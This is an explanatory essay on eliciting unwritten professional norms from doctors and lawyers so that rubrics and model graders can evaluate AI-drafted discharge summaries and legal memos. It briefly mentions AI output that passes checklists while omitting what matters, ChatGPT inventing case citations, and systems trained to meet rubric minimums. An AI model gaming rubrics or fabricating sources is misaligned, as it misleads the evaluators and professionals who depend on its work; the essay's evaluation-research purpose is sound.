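# Eliciting unwritten professional norms to evaluate AI systems in medicine and law

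## What unwritten professional norms are, and why evaluations of AI need them

Doctors and lawyers judge work by many tacit norms, which are requirements they seldom state because they find them obvious. These norms have become a practical problem in evaluating AI systems, because evaluators often score a system's output against a list of stated requirements. An output can meet every requirement on the list and still be work that no competent doctor or lawyer would accept.

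Two examples, both constructed for illustration, show how this happens.

A hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge summaries, which family doctors read to learn what happened to their patients in hospital. For a patient who came in with pneumonia, the draft has the right diagnosis, antibiotics and follow-up date. But on the last morning a nurse took blood for a culture, a test for bacteria that can take days. The laboratory has not yet reported the result, and the draft does not mention the test.

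A law firm partner asks an AI system for a memo on whether a dismissed employee has a good claim against her former employer. The memo gets the statute right, cites real cases and correctly concludes that the claim is strong. But it doesn't mention that, according to the dates in the file, the time to file expires in nine days.

Suppose an evaluator grades both documents with checklists. The medical checklist covers whether the diagnosis, medicines and doses are correct and whether there is a follow-up plan. The checklist for the memo covers whether the law is accurate, the authorities are real and the conclusion follows. Every item is worth checking, and both documents pass. A practitioner rejects both, because she reads each document for what the next person will do with it. A family doctor who doesn't know about the culture will not chase the result, and a strong claim is usually worth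 nothing once the deadline has passed.

Adding the missing line is easy once somebody has seen the failure, but it is hard to know beforehand which lines are missing across hundreds of kinds of task when the people who could supply them would not think to mention them.

The medical example is realistic. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* reports that about 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one test pending. It opens with the real case of a child who was sent home while a urine culture was outstanding. The discharging team did not know about the culture, and nobody followed up the positive result. The child came back days later with urosepsis (a life-threatening reaction to a urinary infection) and needed intensive care before recovering. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, a review, cites a study in which over 60% of discharging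 physicians were unaware of the pending results. So human doctors often break this norm too. A tacit norm is a standard that practitioners apply when they judge work, even though they don't always meet it themselves.

There is also some evidence that scores on stated qualities can miss what makes a clinician uneasy. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Each pair had one summary by a physician and one by a language model, and the clinicians did not know which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences roughly cancelled in the total. However, both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's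 in 85.3%. Lower completeness is an obvious possible explanation for this gap, but the total scores alone would not have shown that there was a gap to explain.

### The basic terms

Each line on a checklist like the ones above is a criterion, which is one statement about an output that a grader can mark as met or not met. A rubric is the set of criteria, usually with points, that a grader uses to score one output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare AI systems on the same work.

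Expert time is expensive, so the grader is often itself a language model. A model grader, also called an LLM (large language model) judge, applies a rubric or picks the better of two outputs. It can grade thousands of outputs in the time a physician needs for a few. But if no criterion in the rubric concerns pending tests, a model grader that follows it will pass the discharge summary every time.

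*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and sorts them by where their criteria come from. Two of its classes are close to tacit norms. "Implicit-expectation" rubrics cover what users expect but never state, and "domain-norm" rubrics take their criteria from established professional standards such as statutes. The pending blood culture fits neither class well, because the patient may not know enough to expect a mention of it and a published standard may not spell it out. Members of the profession hold that expectation, so evaluators have to elicit it from them.

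### Three things that people call tacit

Philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about what it means to know something without saying it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at once or that some of it can never be told. The difference matters to anyone writing a rubric, because a good interviewer can draw out a norm that a doctor has merely not yet stated, but more interviews will not help if nobody could ever state it.

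The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stands in the way of making it explicit, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject. His interest goes back to the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Every successful builder had also talked to someone who had a working laser.

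Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or the expert does not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins calls the latter case "mismatched saliences", and he thinks people can make such knowledge explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist cannot say how she balances, but a physicist can write down the mechanics, and a robot might use the formula. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people and sharing their sense of what is acceptable. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be good enough. He sees no way to make this kind explicit by building step by step on what is known now, although he does not rule out that somebody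 will find one.

For professional work, it helps to adapt this division slightly and keep three things apart:

- Knowledge that nobody can put into words as a general rule. A doctor's sense of how bluntly to give a particular patient bad news is probably like this. It rests on collective knowledge, and any formula for it would soon meet a patient whom it does not fit.
- Knowledge that practitioners could put into words but have not. The pending culture and the nine-day deadline both belong here. Each takes one sentence to state, and the practitioner would agree with the sentence at once.
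- Rules that somebody has written but that people can apply only with judgement. One national standard for discharge summaries, as *Inclusion of Diagnostic Imaging in Orthopaedic Discharge Summaries* notes, lists "Investigation results" as a core element. Does a test without a result yet count? A competent doctor would say that it obviously does. A literal-minded grader could say that there is no result to include.

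In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry applies Collins's scheme to clinical work. One example is a written algorithm for diagnosing a rash. Every step is explicit, but the algorithm still requires judgement, because it is useful only to someone who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn.

Henry and his colleagues also filmed routine visits to the doctor, then interviewed doctors and patients about their thoughts and actions, using the recording as a prompt. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice during the visit. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to turn tacit norms into criteria, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Henry had mostly finished the study before he read Collins's book, so he fitted the categories to the comments afterwards. Interviews also collect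 only what people manage to say, which biases the count towards knowledge that can be put into words.

A practitioner cannot easily sort her own knowledge in this way. Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so "I can't explain it, it's just wrong" may refer to any of them. An essay from King's College London describes a GP with a nagging feeling that she had overlooked something in a difficult consultation. She could not say what was bothering her until she talked it through with ChatGPT on the way home and teased out the intuitions behind the feeling. The essay nevertheless calls for AI systems that strengthen professional intuition instead of demanding that people articulate it. That is a fair warning against treating whatever fits in a rubric as the whole of good practice, but evaluators still need some standard, and a standard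 that leaves out pending tests is a poor one.

People may be able to judge a particular case even when no one can state a rule for it. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. She made that comparison easily, though nobody could write a general formula for kindness in doctors. So an evaluator who can't get a rule from a practitioner can still collect the practitioner's judgements on particular cases.

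*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes one of Collins's examples of tacit knowledge. Early laser builders used a short lead at the top of the device because they copied designs that had one, without knowing that its length mattered. The paper objects that Collins treats what the task required as something the builders knew. This distinction mostly doesn't matter to evaluators, who grade the discharge summary and not the doctor's mind. But the example suggests that some features of good professional work may survive only as habits and templates, and asking people about their reasons will not reveal them.

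### How evaluators test AI in the two professions

Many people already rely on these systems. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found a similar share, 32%, had done so in the past year. Nearly all of Pew's chatbot health users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but their ratings offer limited reassurance because patients are badly placed to notice what a doctor would have added.

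The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians use at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who are unsure what their practice offers. About 30% use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, a use close to the first example. Growth has been fastest in tools that answer clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of one such platform, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors.

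Estimates of AI use among lawyers depend on what surveys measure. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of individual respondents use AI at work. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, asked about organisations' use of generative AI and got 41% for law firms and 47% for corporate legal departments.

Evaluators have four main ways of testing such systems, and the two constructed examples are a handy check on each.

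The cheapest way to evaluate an AI system is to give it exam questions, often multiple-choice ones like those in medical licensing and bar exams, and count the correct answers. This tests knowledge, but whoever wrote the question has already picked out the facts that matter and asked about them. In both examples, the failure lies in not noticing something that nobody asked about.

An expert writes a reference answer, and a grader checks how well the AI's output matches it. The grader catches the missing blood culture only if the expert happened to include the test in the reference answer.

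Expert rubrics break the judgement into criteria. The best-known medical case is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements from it, each recording whether a physician thought a response met a single criterion. HealthBench's developers compared a model grader with such judgements and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This result is reassuring about how the listed criteria are graded, but it provides no evidence about whether the rubrics omit criteria they should include.

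The remaining method is comparative judgement, in which a practitioner sees two outputs and says which is better, without a list of criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which physicians preferred language models' answers to clinicians' answers on most of the qualities they rated. A lawyer comparing two memos can choose the one that includes the deadline even if she would never have thought to put deadlines in a rubric. But if both memos omit the deadline, she still has to choose one of them as better.

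None of the four has become the accepted standard. In *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) write that health AI has no settled benchmarks for good performance, and that law faces the same difficulty. They also quote the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, as saying that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The underlying problem is validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Physicians want proof before they adopt these tools. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity as important, but a validator who works from an incomplete list of requirements will not give them that proof.

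To fill the gaps in the list, evaluators start with elicitation, any structured way of getting practitioners to reveal the norms they apply, such as interviewing them or watching them correct an AI draft. They then write each norm as a criterion that a person or a model grader can mark, for instance "the summary names every test still pending and who will follow it up". Finally, they check whether independent graders using the criterion give the same work the same mark, and whether practitioners would accept the work that passes.

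## Why experts leave obvious requirements unstated

Suppose an evaluator asks a hospital doctor what a good discharge summary must contain. The doctor lists the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up, but not pending tests. Yet she objects at once when shown a summary that omits a pending culture. She evidently had the norm all along but didn't state it when asked.

Experts may leave obvious requirements unstated for at least five reasons. Each would lead to omissions in different places, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Much of the evidence comes from research on teaching, where experts are at least trying to tell learners everything that matters.

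### Practice makes steps automatic

With enough practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task, so they have trouble reporting them. A medical student reading her first chest X-ray works through it region by region and can repeat the steps afterwards, while an experienced radiologist looks at the same image and sees pneumonia. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes research in which people thought aloud while they worked. Novices went step by step, which left traces in memory that they could put into words. Experts working in their own field had less access to such traces.

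If automaticity is the cause, experts should omit more as they gain experience, so a junior doctor might list more requirements than a consultant. Omissions should be worst for things the expert does often and fast. A direct question shouldn't reliably help, because the expert has no memory to consult. She may well answer anyway, since people asked about something they never noticed tend to infer a plausible answer.

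This can happen in desk work too. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) examined how psychology researchers with varying expertise explained their own reasoning while they designed a simulated experiment and analysed its data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent when the thinking was more abstract, such as building a mental model or sizing up a situation, and doctors and lawyers do a lot of both.

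Feldon asked participants to explain how they reached their results, but evaluators writing a rubric mostly need to know what the finished document must contain. A lawyer who can't explain how she noticed a deadline in a file may still be able to say that a memo on the claim must include it. Automaticity more convincingly explains why experts leave norms unstated when they sense a problem before they have a reason, for instance that a letter to the other side is slightly too aggressive.

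### Experts misjudge what other people know

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and they overestimate how many others know it. Psychologists and economists call this the curse of knowledge. It is similar to Collins's "mismatched saliences".

Education researchers use the term "expert blind spot" for a version of this problem, in which people with advanced knowledge of a subject make assumptions about learners that conflict with how learners perform. In one study that Nathan and colleagues report, 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems, some written as bare equations and others in words, by how hard their students would find them. Students who had completed a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than half of the verbal problems.

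The 39 high school teachers expected the reverse, that story problems would be harder than equations. They reasoned that an equation is "pure math", while a student has to translate a story into an equation before solving it. The rank correlation between their ranking and the students' results was 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, it was 0.73.

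A correlation over six categories of problem is a crude measure, and the two groups of teachers differ in the age of the children they teach as well as in their mathematics. Nathan and Petrosino addressed some of this in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study of 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Trainees with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, regardless of their training programme or what they planned to teach.

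These are errors about what learners find difficult, and they don't by themselves show that experts leave things out. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) studied what experts say by having experts and beginners explain an electronic wiring task to novices. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners did, and fewer concrete ones.

The curse of knowledge predicts vague requirements as well as missing ones. Another doctor will understand that "The summary should make for a safe handover" covers pending tests, but a literal-minded grader can't tell from it what to check. The curse also predicts that the expert will fill the gap easily once somebody asks what she means, because she already knows the answer.

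### Speakers leave out what they take to be shared

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because people assume that others are cooperating. One principle he thought they follow, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. How much that is depends on common ground, which is what the speaker and listener both know and know they share. Someone who says she has booked a table for eight does not add that the restaurant will serve food.

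On this account, the doctor can be right about what her listener knows, whereas under the curse of knowledge she is wrong. The evaluator who interviews her may already know that pending tests matter, so she has no need to say it. But the requirement is then missing from the list given to a model grader, which marks only what is on that list.

Stating an obvious requirement can also offend a colleague. A partner who asks a senior associate to "please check that the cases exist" implies that she has some reason to doubt him, because listeners assume that people have a point when they state the obvious. An expert who wants to be polite will therefore leave out the requirements that a rubric most needs.

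If this is the cause, omissions should depend on the audience. The same doctor would tell a medical student more than she tells a fellow consultant, and she would leave out the most when writing criteria that other doctors will review. An instruction to include the obvious should help somewhat, but it won't solve the problem by itself because she still has to guess what is obvious to whom.

### Some norms come to mind only when somebody breaks them

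People have no reason to think about a requirement that everyone meets. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to act like lodgers in their family homes, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Their families were bewildered or angry and demanded explanations. Presumably none of these families had an explicit rule against being so formal at home, and none would have thought of one in an interview.

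In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Other judges began to require lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text drafted with AI. American lawyers already vouched for their filings by signing them, but few partners would have thought to tell an associate that cited cases must be real, because associates hardly ever made cases up.

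If norms stay hidden for this reason, seeing flawed work should prompt practitioners to state requirements they had not listed beforehand, and which requirements they state should depend on the flaws they have seen. This complicates evaluations of AI, because a law partner's sense of what can go wrong comes from years of correcting human associates, and a language model may fail in ways that no associate would.

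### A written norm can become a legal risk

If a hospital writes that "the discharging doctor must name every pending test," the lawyer of any patient whose doctor forgets can cite that rule in a lawsuit. Many doctors do forget, so a hospital might prefer to rely on their good sense instead of writing the norm down, and a doctor might prefer not to endorse a standard that she and her colleagues regularly miss.

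The idea that fear of liability keeps professional norms unwritten is largely conjecture. There is evidence that people who draft professional rules worry about liability. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states model their own rules for lawyers, state that breaking a rule should not in itself give anyone grounds to sue, though a breach may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. But the drafters wrote the rules anyway and added this disclaimer, which counts slightly against the idea.

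Comparing the norms practitioners list in confidence with the norms they will sign their names to would give better evidence. If legal risk is one reason experts leave norms unstated, the confidential list should be longer, and most of the extra items should be norms that practitioners often break.

### What surgeons left out when they taught

The best-known counts of what experts omit come from surgery. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) at a level suited to a doctor in the second year of specialist training. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The investigators told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and discussed whether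 the filmed account had been complete.

The next step was cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for recovering the decisions and cues behind skilled work. This study used structured interviews. The interviewer reviewed the recordings and asked each surgeon probing questions about the decisions in the procedure and the parts that were hardest to think through.

From these interviews the investigators drew up a list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, and checked the transcripts of the teaching against both. The surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When the investigators gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions they were 43%, 25% and 38%. (Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decisions as 14 in their text and 16 in their abstract and appendix. The percentages fit 16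 better, since 25% of 14 would be three and a half decisions.)

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar exercise with the cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three experts taught the procedure on camera. The investigators then used cognitive task analysis with them and three other surgeons, and compared the teaching with a reference list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

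Both research teams attribute these omissions to automaticity. That probably explains some of them, especially the low scores for manual technique. However, the colonoscopy list begins with obtaining informed consent and checking that the equipment works, and surgeons remain aware that patients have to consent. Sullivan and colleagues report only totals, not which items each surgeon missed. But if a surgeon did leave out consent when describing the procedure, it was more likely because a doctor in training already knows about it, or because it happened before the camera was running.

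Some decisions also come up only with certain patients. A surgeon chooses between a hot and a cold wire snare only when there is a polyp to remove. One of the 26 "essential" steps is labeled "optional". Sullivan and colleagues filmed each surgeon only once, and they acknowledge that a harder case might have prompted the surgeons to recall more.

Automaticity is a less natural explanation for the cricothyrotomy. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* that even expert surgeons do not perform it very often. It's hard to see how repetition could have made a rare operation automatic, although surgeons do its parts, such as making an incision, all the time.

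The instruction to be thorough should have weakened the usual conversational reasons for brevity, yet large omissions remained. This is some evidence against a purely Gricean explanation, but not strong evidence, because people also judge what counts as thorough by their audience. Neither study varied the audience or compared experts with beginners, so their results can't separate the causes.

### Where the "70%" comes from

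Advocates of cognitive task analysis often cite the figure that experts leave out roughly 70% of their decisions when they explain a complex task. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark, 2011) states this figure without qualification, but the text is a short announcement of a training workshop in the method and gives no source for the number.

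The closest research result is in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The article came out a year after the workshop, but the group may have had the result earlier, since Campbell and colleagues cite a 2008 technical report by several of the same researchers on medical events in Iraq.

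Clark and colleagues report a second 70% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. They found the interview "approximately 70% more complete and accurate" than unaided recall. If the interview produces a complete account of 100 items, and that is 70% more than unaided recall produces, then recall produces about 59 items and omits 41%.

MindEdge, an online-learning company, says on its website that experts "can't tell you 70% of what they do". This version of the claim turns a share of decisions into a share of everything experts do, and a failure to mention something into an inability to mention it. The surgical results support neither change. The cricothyrotomy teachers left out about half of the actions, and the colonoscopy teachers mentioned between 46% and 61% of the steps. The cricothyrotomy surgeons described considerably more once an interviewer prompted them, so they could state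 at least part of what they had left out.

The narrower claim about decisions has better support. The results are consistent, at nearly 70% for the shunt, 73% for the cricothyrotomy and between 57% and 75% for the colonoscopy, but there are reasons not to rely on this consistency.

These numbers come from very few people. Four surgeons gave the unaided descriptions of the shunt, and three taught each of the other two procedures. The 73% is 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities, based on three people and five decisions. The studies are also not independent. Richard Clark co-wrote the workshop announcement and the colonoscopy and shunt studies, and the cricothyrotomy surgeons taught at his university, the University of Southern California.

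The reference lists are a more serious problem. Sullivan and colleagues looked for an established list of the steps and decisions in a colonoscopy and found none. They had a single analyst make one from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching they then scored. Such a list contains only what came up in the interviews, so the interviews are bound to look complete when compared with it.

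Pooling several surgeons' answers can also make a complete description look incomplete. Suppose three surgeons each perform 20 steps, of which 14 are common to all three and 6 are personal habits that the others don't share. The pooled list has 14 + 18 = 32 steps. A surgeon who describes every step she performs will score 20 out of 32, or about 63%, and will appear to have left out more than a third of the procedure.

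The investigators took some precautions. Sullivan and colleagues kept only the steps that they classed as essential. Campbell and colleagues built a cricothyrotomy list, probably the one behind the 2014 results, by interviewing six trauma surgeons. They let each surgeon correct the document from their own interview, merged the six documents, and sent the merged version to all six for revision, so presumably all six accepted the final list.

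Surgeons may accept a step that they don't do themselves, though. According to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 items without prompting and 31 with it. Some of the 15 items still missing after prompting may be other people's practice. Without prompting, surgeons left out more than half of the full list, but only about a third of the 31 items they eventually described.

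Measured rates of omission could also be too low. If some steps are so automatic that no interview recovers them, they are missing from the reference list too, and their omission is not counted.

One experiment suggests that the items experts leave out are useful to learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the cricothyrotomy either in the usual way or from materials that drew on the interviews. When they performed the procedure on a model, the group taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 and the other group scored 15.14. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, and the two groups did not differ significantly on a knowledge test. An item that experts forgot to mention is also only a candidate for a rubric until somebody shows that work without it is worse.

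### Written work and legal work

Any argument that applies these percentages to discharge summaries or legal memos should include a warning, because the surgeons were teaching with a patient in front of them or describing work they do with their hands. Explaining how to guide a camera round a bend in the bowel has no close counterpart in judging a document. A lawyer drafting criteria can sit at a desk with time to think and old memos to consult, which should reduce omissions. But an operation follows a fixed order, so each step helps the surgeon recall the next, and a memo gives its reader less help of that kind.

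*Tell me what you know*, a medical education study, is closer to written clinical work. Student volunteers from seven medical schools did a written recall task right after a 120-question test, so that researchers could study their illness scripts, the mental pictures of diseases that clinicians build up. The study does not show how often clinical writing leaves things out, because the participants were not experienced doctors and the task covered what they knew rather than what they would require of a document.

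Feldon's study of psychologists is a better guide to how lawyers might fare than the surgical studies are, because designing a study and planning a case both involve weighing evidence and anticipating objections. His result is a reason to distrust a lawyer's account of how she reasons, but neither his study nor the surgical studies show what percentage of requirements she would leave off a list.

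A simple study could give a rough estimate of that percentage. Researchers could ask twenty employment lawyers to list what a memo on a dismissal claim must contain, then give the same lawyers a set of memos with one serious defect each. The estimate would be the share of defects that a lawyer rejects but did not cover in her own list. Comparing each lawyer's list with her own later judgements would also avoid the pooled list that makes the surgical figures hard to interpret.

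### When it helps to ask again

When an expert lists only a few requirements, the easiest follow-up is to ask "Anything else?" Whether this works depends on why the list is short.

Rewording the request should work best when experts leave requirements out to keep a conversation brief, provided that the evaluator also changes the intended reader. For example, the evaluator can ask the doctor to write for a temporary clerk who will do exactly what the list says and nothing more. The doctor can then no longer assume that the reader knows about pending tests, and mentioning them is no longer rude.

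Imagining a clerk helps less against the curse of knowledge, because the doctor still has to imagine what someone else doesn't know, which she is bad at. A real outsider who keeps asking "How would I check that?" is better, and a different expert might be better still. Nathan and colleagues describe a study by Grossman of six English teachers who knew their subject well. When choosing books for a hypothetical ninth-grade class, the three without teacher training chose mostly literary classics (72%), while the three with training chose mostly books that appeal to adolescents (78%). The sample is too small to prove much, but the contrast suggests that experts can avoid the blind spot if they also know their audience. For discharge summaries, suitable experts might be the family doctors who receive them, or a consultant who corrects junior doctors' drafts every week.

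Asking a doctor again about a norm that has become automatic can do harm, because she feels she ought to say something and offers a neat reason that may not be the one she acts on. It is safer to give her something to react to, such as a recording of her own work or a real draft to correct.

Some norms occur to experts only when somebody breaks them, so no number of questions about good work will reveal them. The evaluator has to show experts examples of bad work. For an AI system, these should include real outputs from the system, since the bad examples experts already know come from people.

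If a doctor is keeping quiet for legal reasons, rewording the question won't address her concern. She may need a promise that nobody will attach her name to the criteria or present them as her hospital's policy.

An evaluator seldom knows in advance which of these reasons applies, but can get a rough idea by stating the missing norm to the doctor and listening to her reply. "Obviously" suggests that she thought it went without saying, or that she had never had occasion to say it. A pause followed by an elaborate justification suggests that she is working out an answer on the spot. "Yes, but don't put that in writing" means that she knows the norm but doesn't want it recorded. However, people readily agree with any requirement that sounds sensible, so an evaluator who adds every norm that a doctor nods at may end up with a rubric that fails summaries she would happily sign.

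## What the written rules of medicine and law leave to judgement

An evaluator doesn't have to elicit every norm, because she can look up the answers to many questions in statutes, court judgments, clinical guidelines and codes of conduct. But most of these texts also use words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", which leave some decisions to the practitioner. Court decisions explain some of what these words require in practice, but the evaluator has to learn most of it from practitioners.

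### Medicine

A doctor is legally negligent if her work falls below the standard of care. In England, that standard comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper.

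Under this test, the court must ask doctors what good treatment requires, because the test does not list it. A negligence trial is therefore a kind of elicitation, in which expert witnesses say what they would accept from a colleague. They might say that a doctor who sends a patient home before a test result arrives must make sure that somebody will receive it. Forty years later, in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority, the House of Lords allowed judges to reject expert opinion that lacks a "logical basis", but expected them to do so rarely.

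Since Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), UK doctors no longer set the standard for which risks patients must be told about. An obstetrician did not tell a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and her son has severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take "reasonable care" to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. For example, a hand surgeon should tell a pianist about a small chance of a stiff finger.

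An evaluator therefore needs to ask patients as well as doctors which risks an AI-drafted consent letter must include. But in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to raise.

American courts usually compare a doctor accused of negligence with a reasonably competent physician in similar circumstances. Such a physician would, for example, tell a patient who leaves the emergency department with unexplained chest pain which symptoms mean he should return. Some states treat the profession's customs as close to decisive, while others let a court find the custom itself too lax. In Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye specialists negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, even though their profession did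 not routinely test anyone under 40. The court's reason was that the test was cheap and harmless. A survey of eye specialists in 1973 would have recorded a norm that the court rejected a year later.

Clinical guidelines are much more specific than the law, and an evaluator can turn many of their recommendations straight into criteria. But the guidelines still leave room for judgement. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians that its guidelines do not override their responsibility to make decisions "appropriate to the circumstances of the individual". A guideline on cholesterol may recommend a statin for anyone above a certain risk of heart disease, but doctors don't start one for a patient with weeks to live, because the benefit takes years to arrive. An AI system that recommended a statin for that patient could still pass a checklist copied from the guideline.

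Codes of conduct are vaguer. *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's code for British doctors, requires them to share "all relevant information" with others who care for the patient. Doctors must use judgement to see that this covers a culture whose result is still pending, as they must with the discharge standard that lists "Investigation results". The code also tells doctors to use their professional judgement in applying it, so its drafters evidently did not intend it as a checklist.

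Obtaining a patient's consent involves both a written form and an unwritten skill. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues describe how American hospitals standardise their consent forms, while senior physicians teach trainees the conversation by informal apprenticeship. Trainees learn how to build rapport and go beyond what is on the page. One such norm might be to stop explaining when a patient is too frightened to take anything in, and come back later. Menon and colleagues also warn policymakers that any rule encourages people to do only the minimum needed to comply. The same warning applies to rubrics, especially if developers train a system to score well on them.

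### Law

The American Bar Association's Model Rules define "reasonable", when it describes a lawyer's conduct, as the conduct of "a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer". This definition refers back to lawyers without specifying what they should do. The table lists the open-ended wording in four of the duties that matter most for AI output, each with an unwritten norm of the sort that practitioners use to interpret it. These norms are illustrations that practitioners would have to confirm.

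| Duty | Wording that leaves room | A norm that could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (Rule 1.1) | Preparation "reasonably necessary" for the representation | Check that no later decision has overruled a case before relying on it |
| Communication (Rule 1.4) | Keep the client "reasonably informed" | Phone a client with bad news before sending her the judgment |
| Confidentiality (Rule 1.6) | "Reasonable efforts" to prevent disclosure | Remove names and hidden comments before reusing another client's contract |
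| Candour to the court (Rule 3.3) | Disclose authority that is "directly adverse" | Deal with a damaging case even if one could argue that it is only indirectly adverse |

The word "reasonable" is also a problem in interviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes research on what quantities laypeople consider reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. A mixture of what people thought average and what they thought ideal predicted their answers better than either alone. If practitioners think the same way, a doctor asked about "reasonable" handling of pending tests will blend what colleagues do with what they should do. The two differ widely for pending tests, so it is better to ask about each separately.

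Some norms that look tacit are written down in the commentary on the rules. The official comment on the rule about diligence warns that a lawyer who overlooks a statute of limitations may destroy the client's legal position. An evaluator who read it could have thought of the nine-day deadline in the dismissed employee's case without interviewing anyone. But the comment doesn't say that an associate who has been asked only whether a claim is strong should put the deadline at the top of the memo.

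The bar association applied these duties to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists the opinion's main themes as the four duties above, along with supervision and reasonable fees. According to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, lawyers must have a "reasonable understanding" of the technology or consult someone who does, and keep up as it changes.

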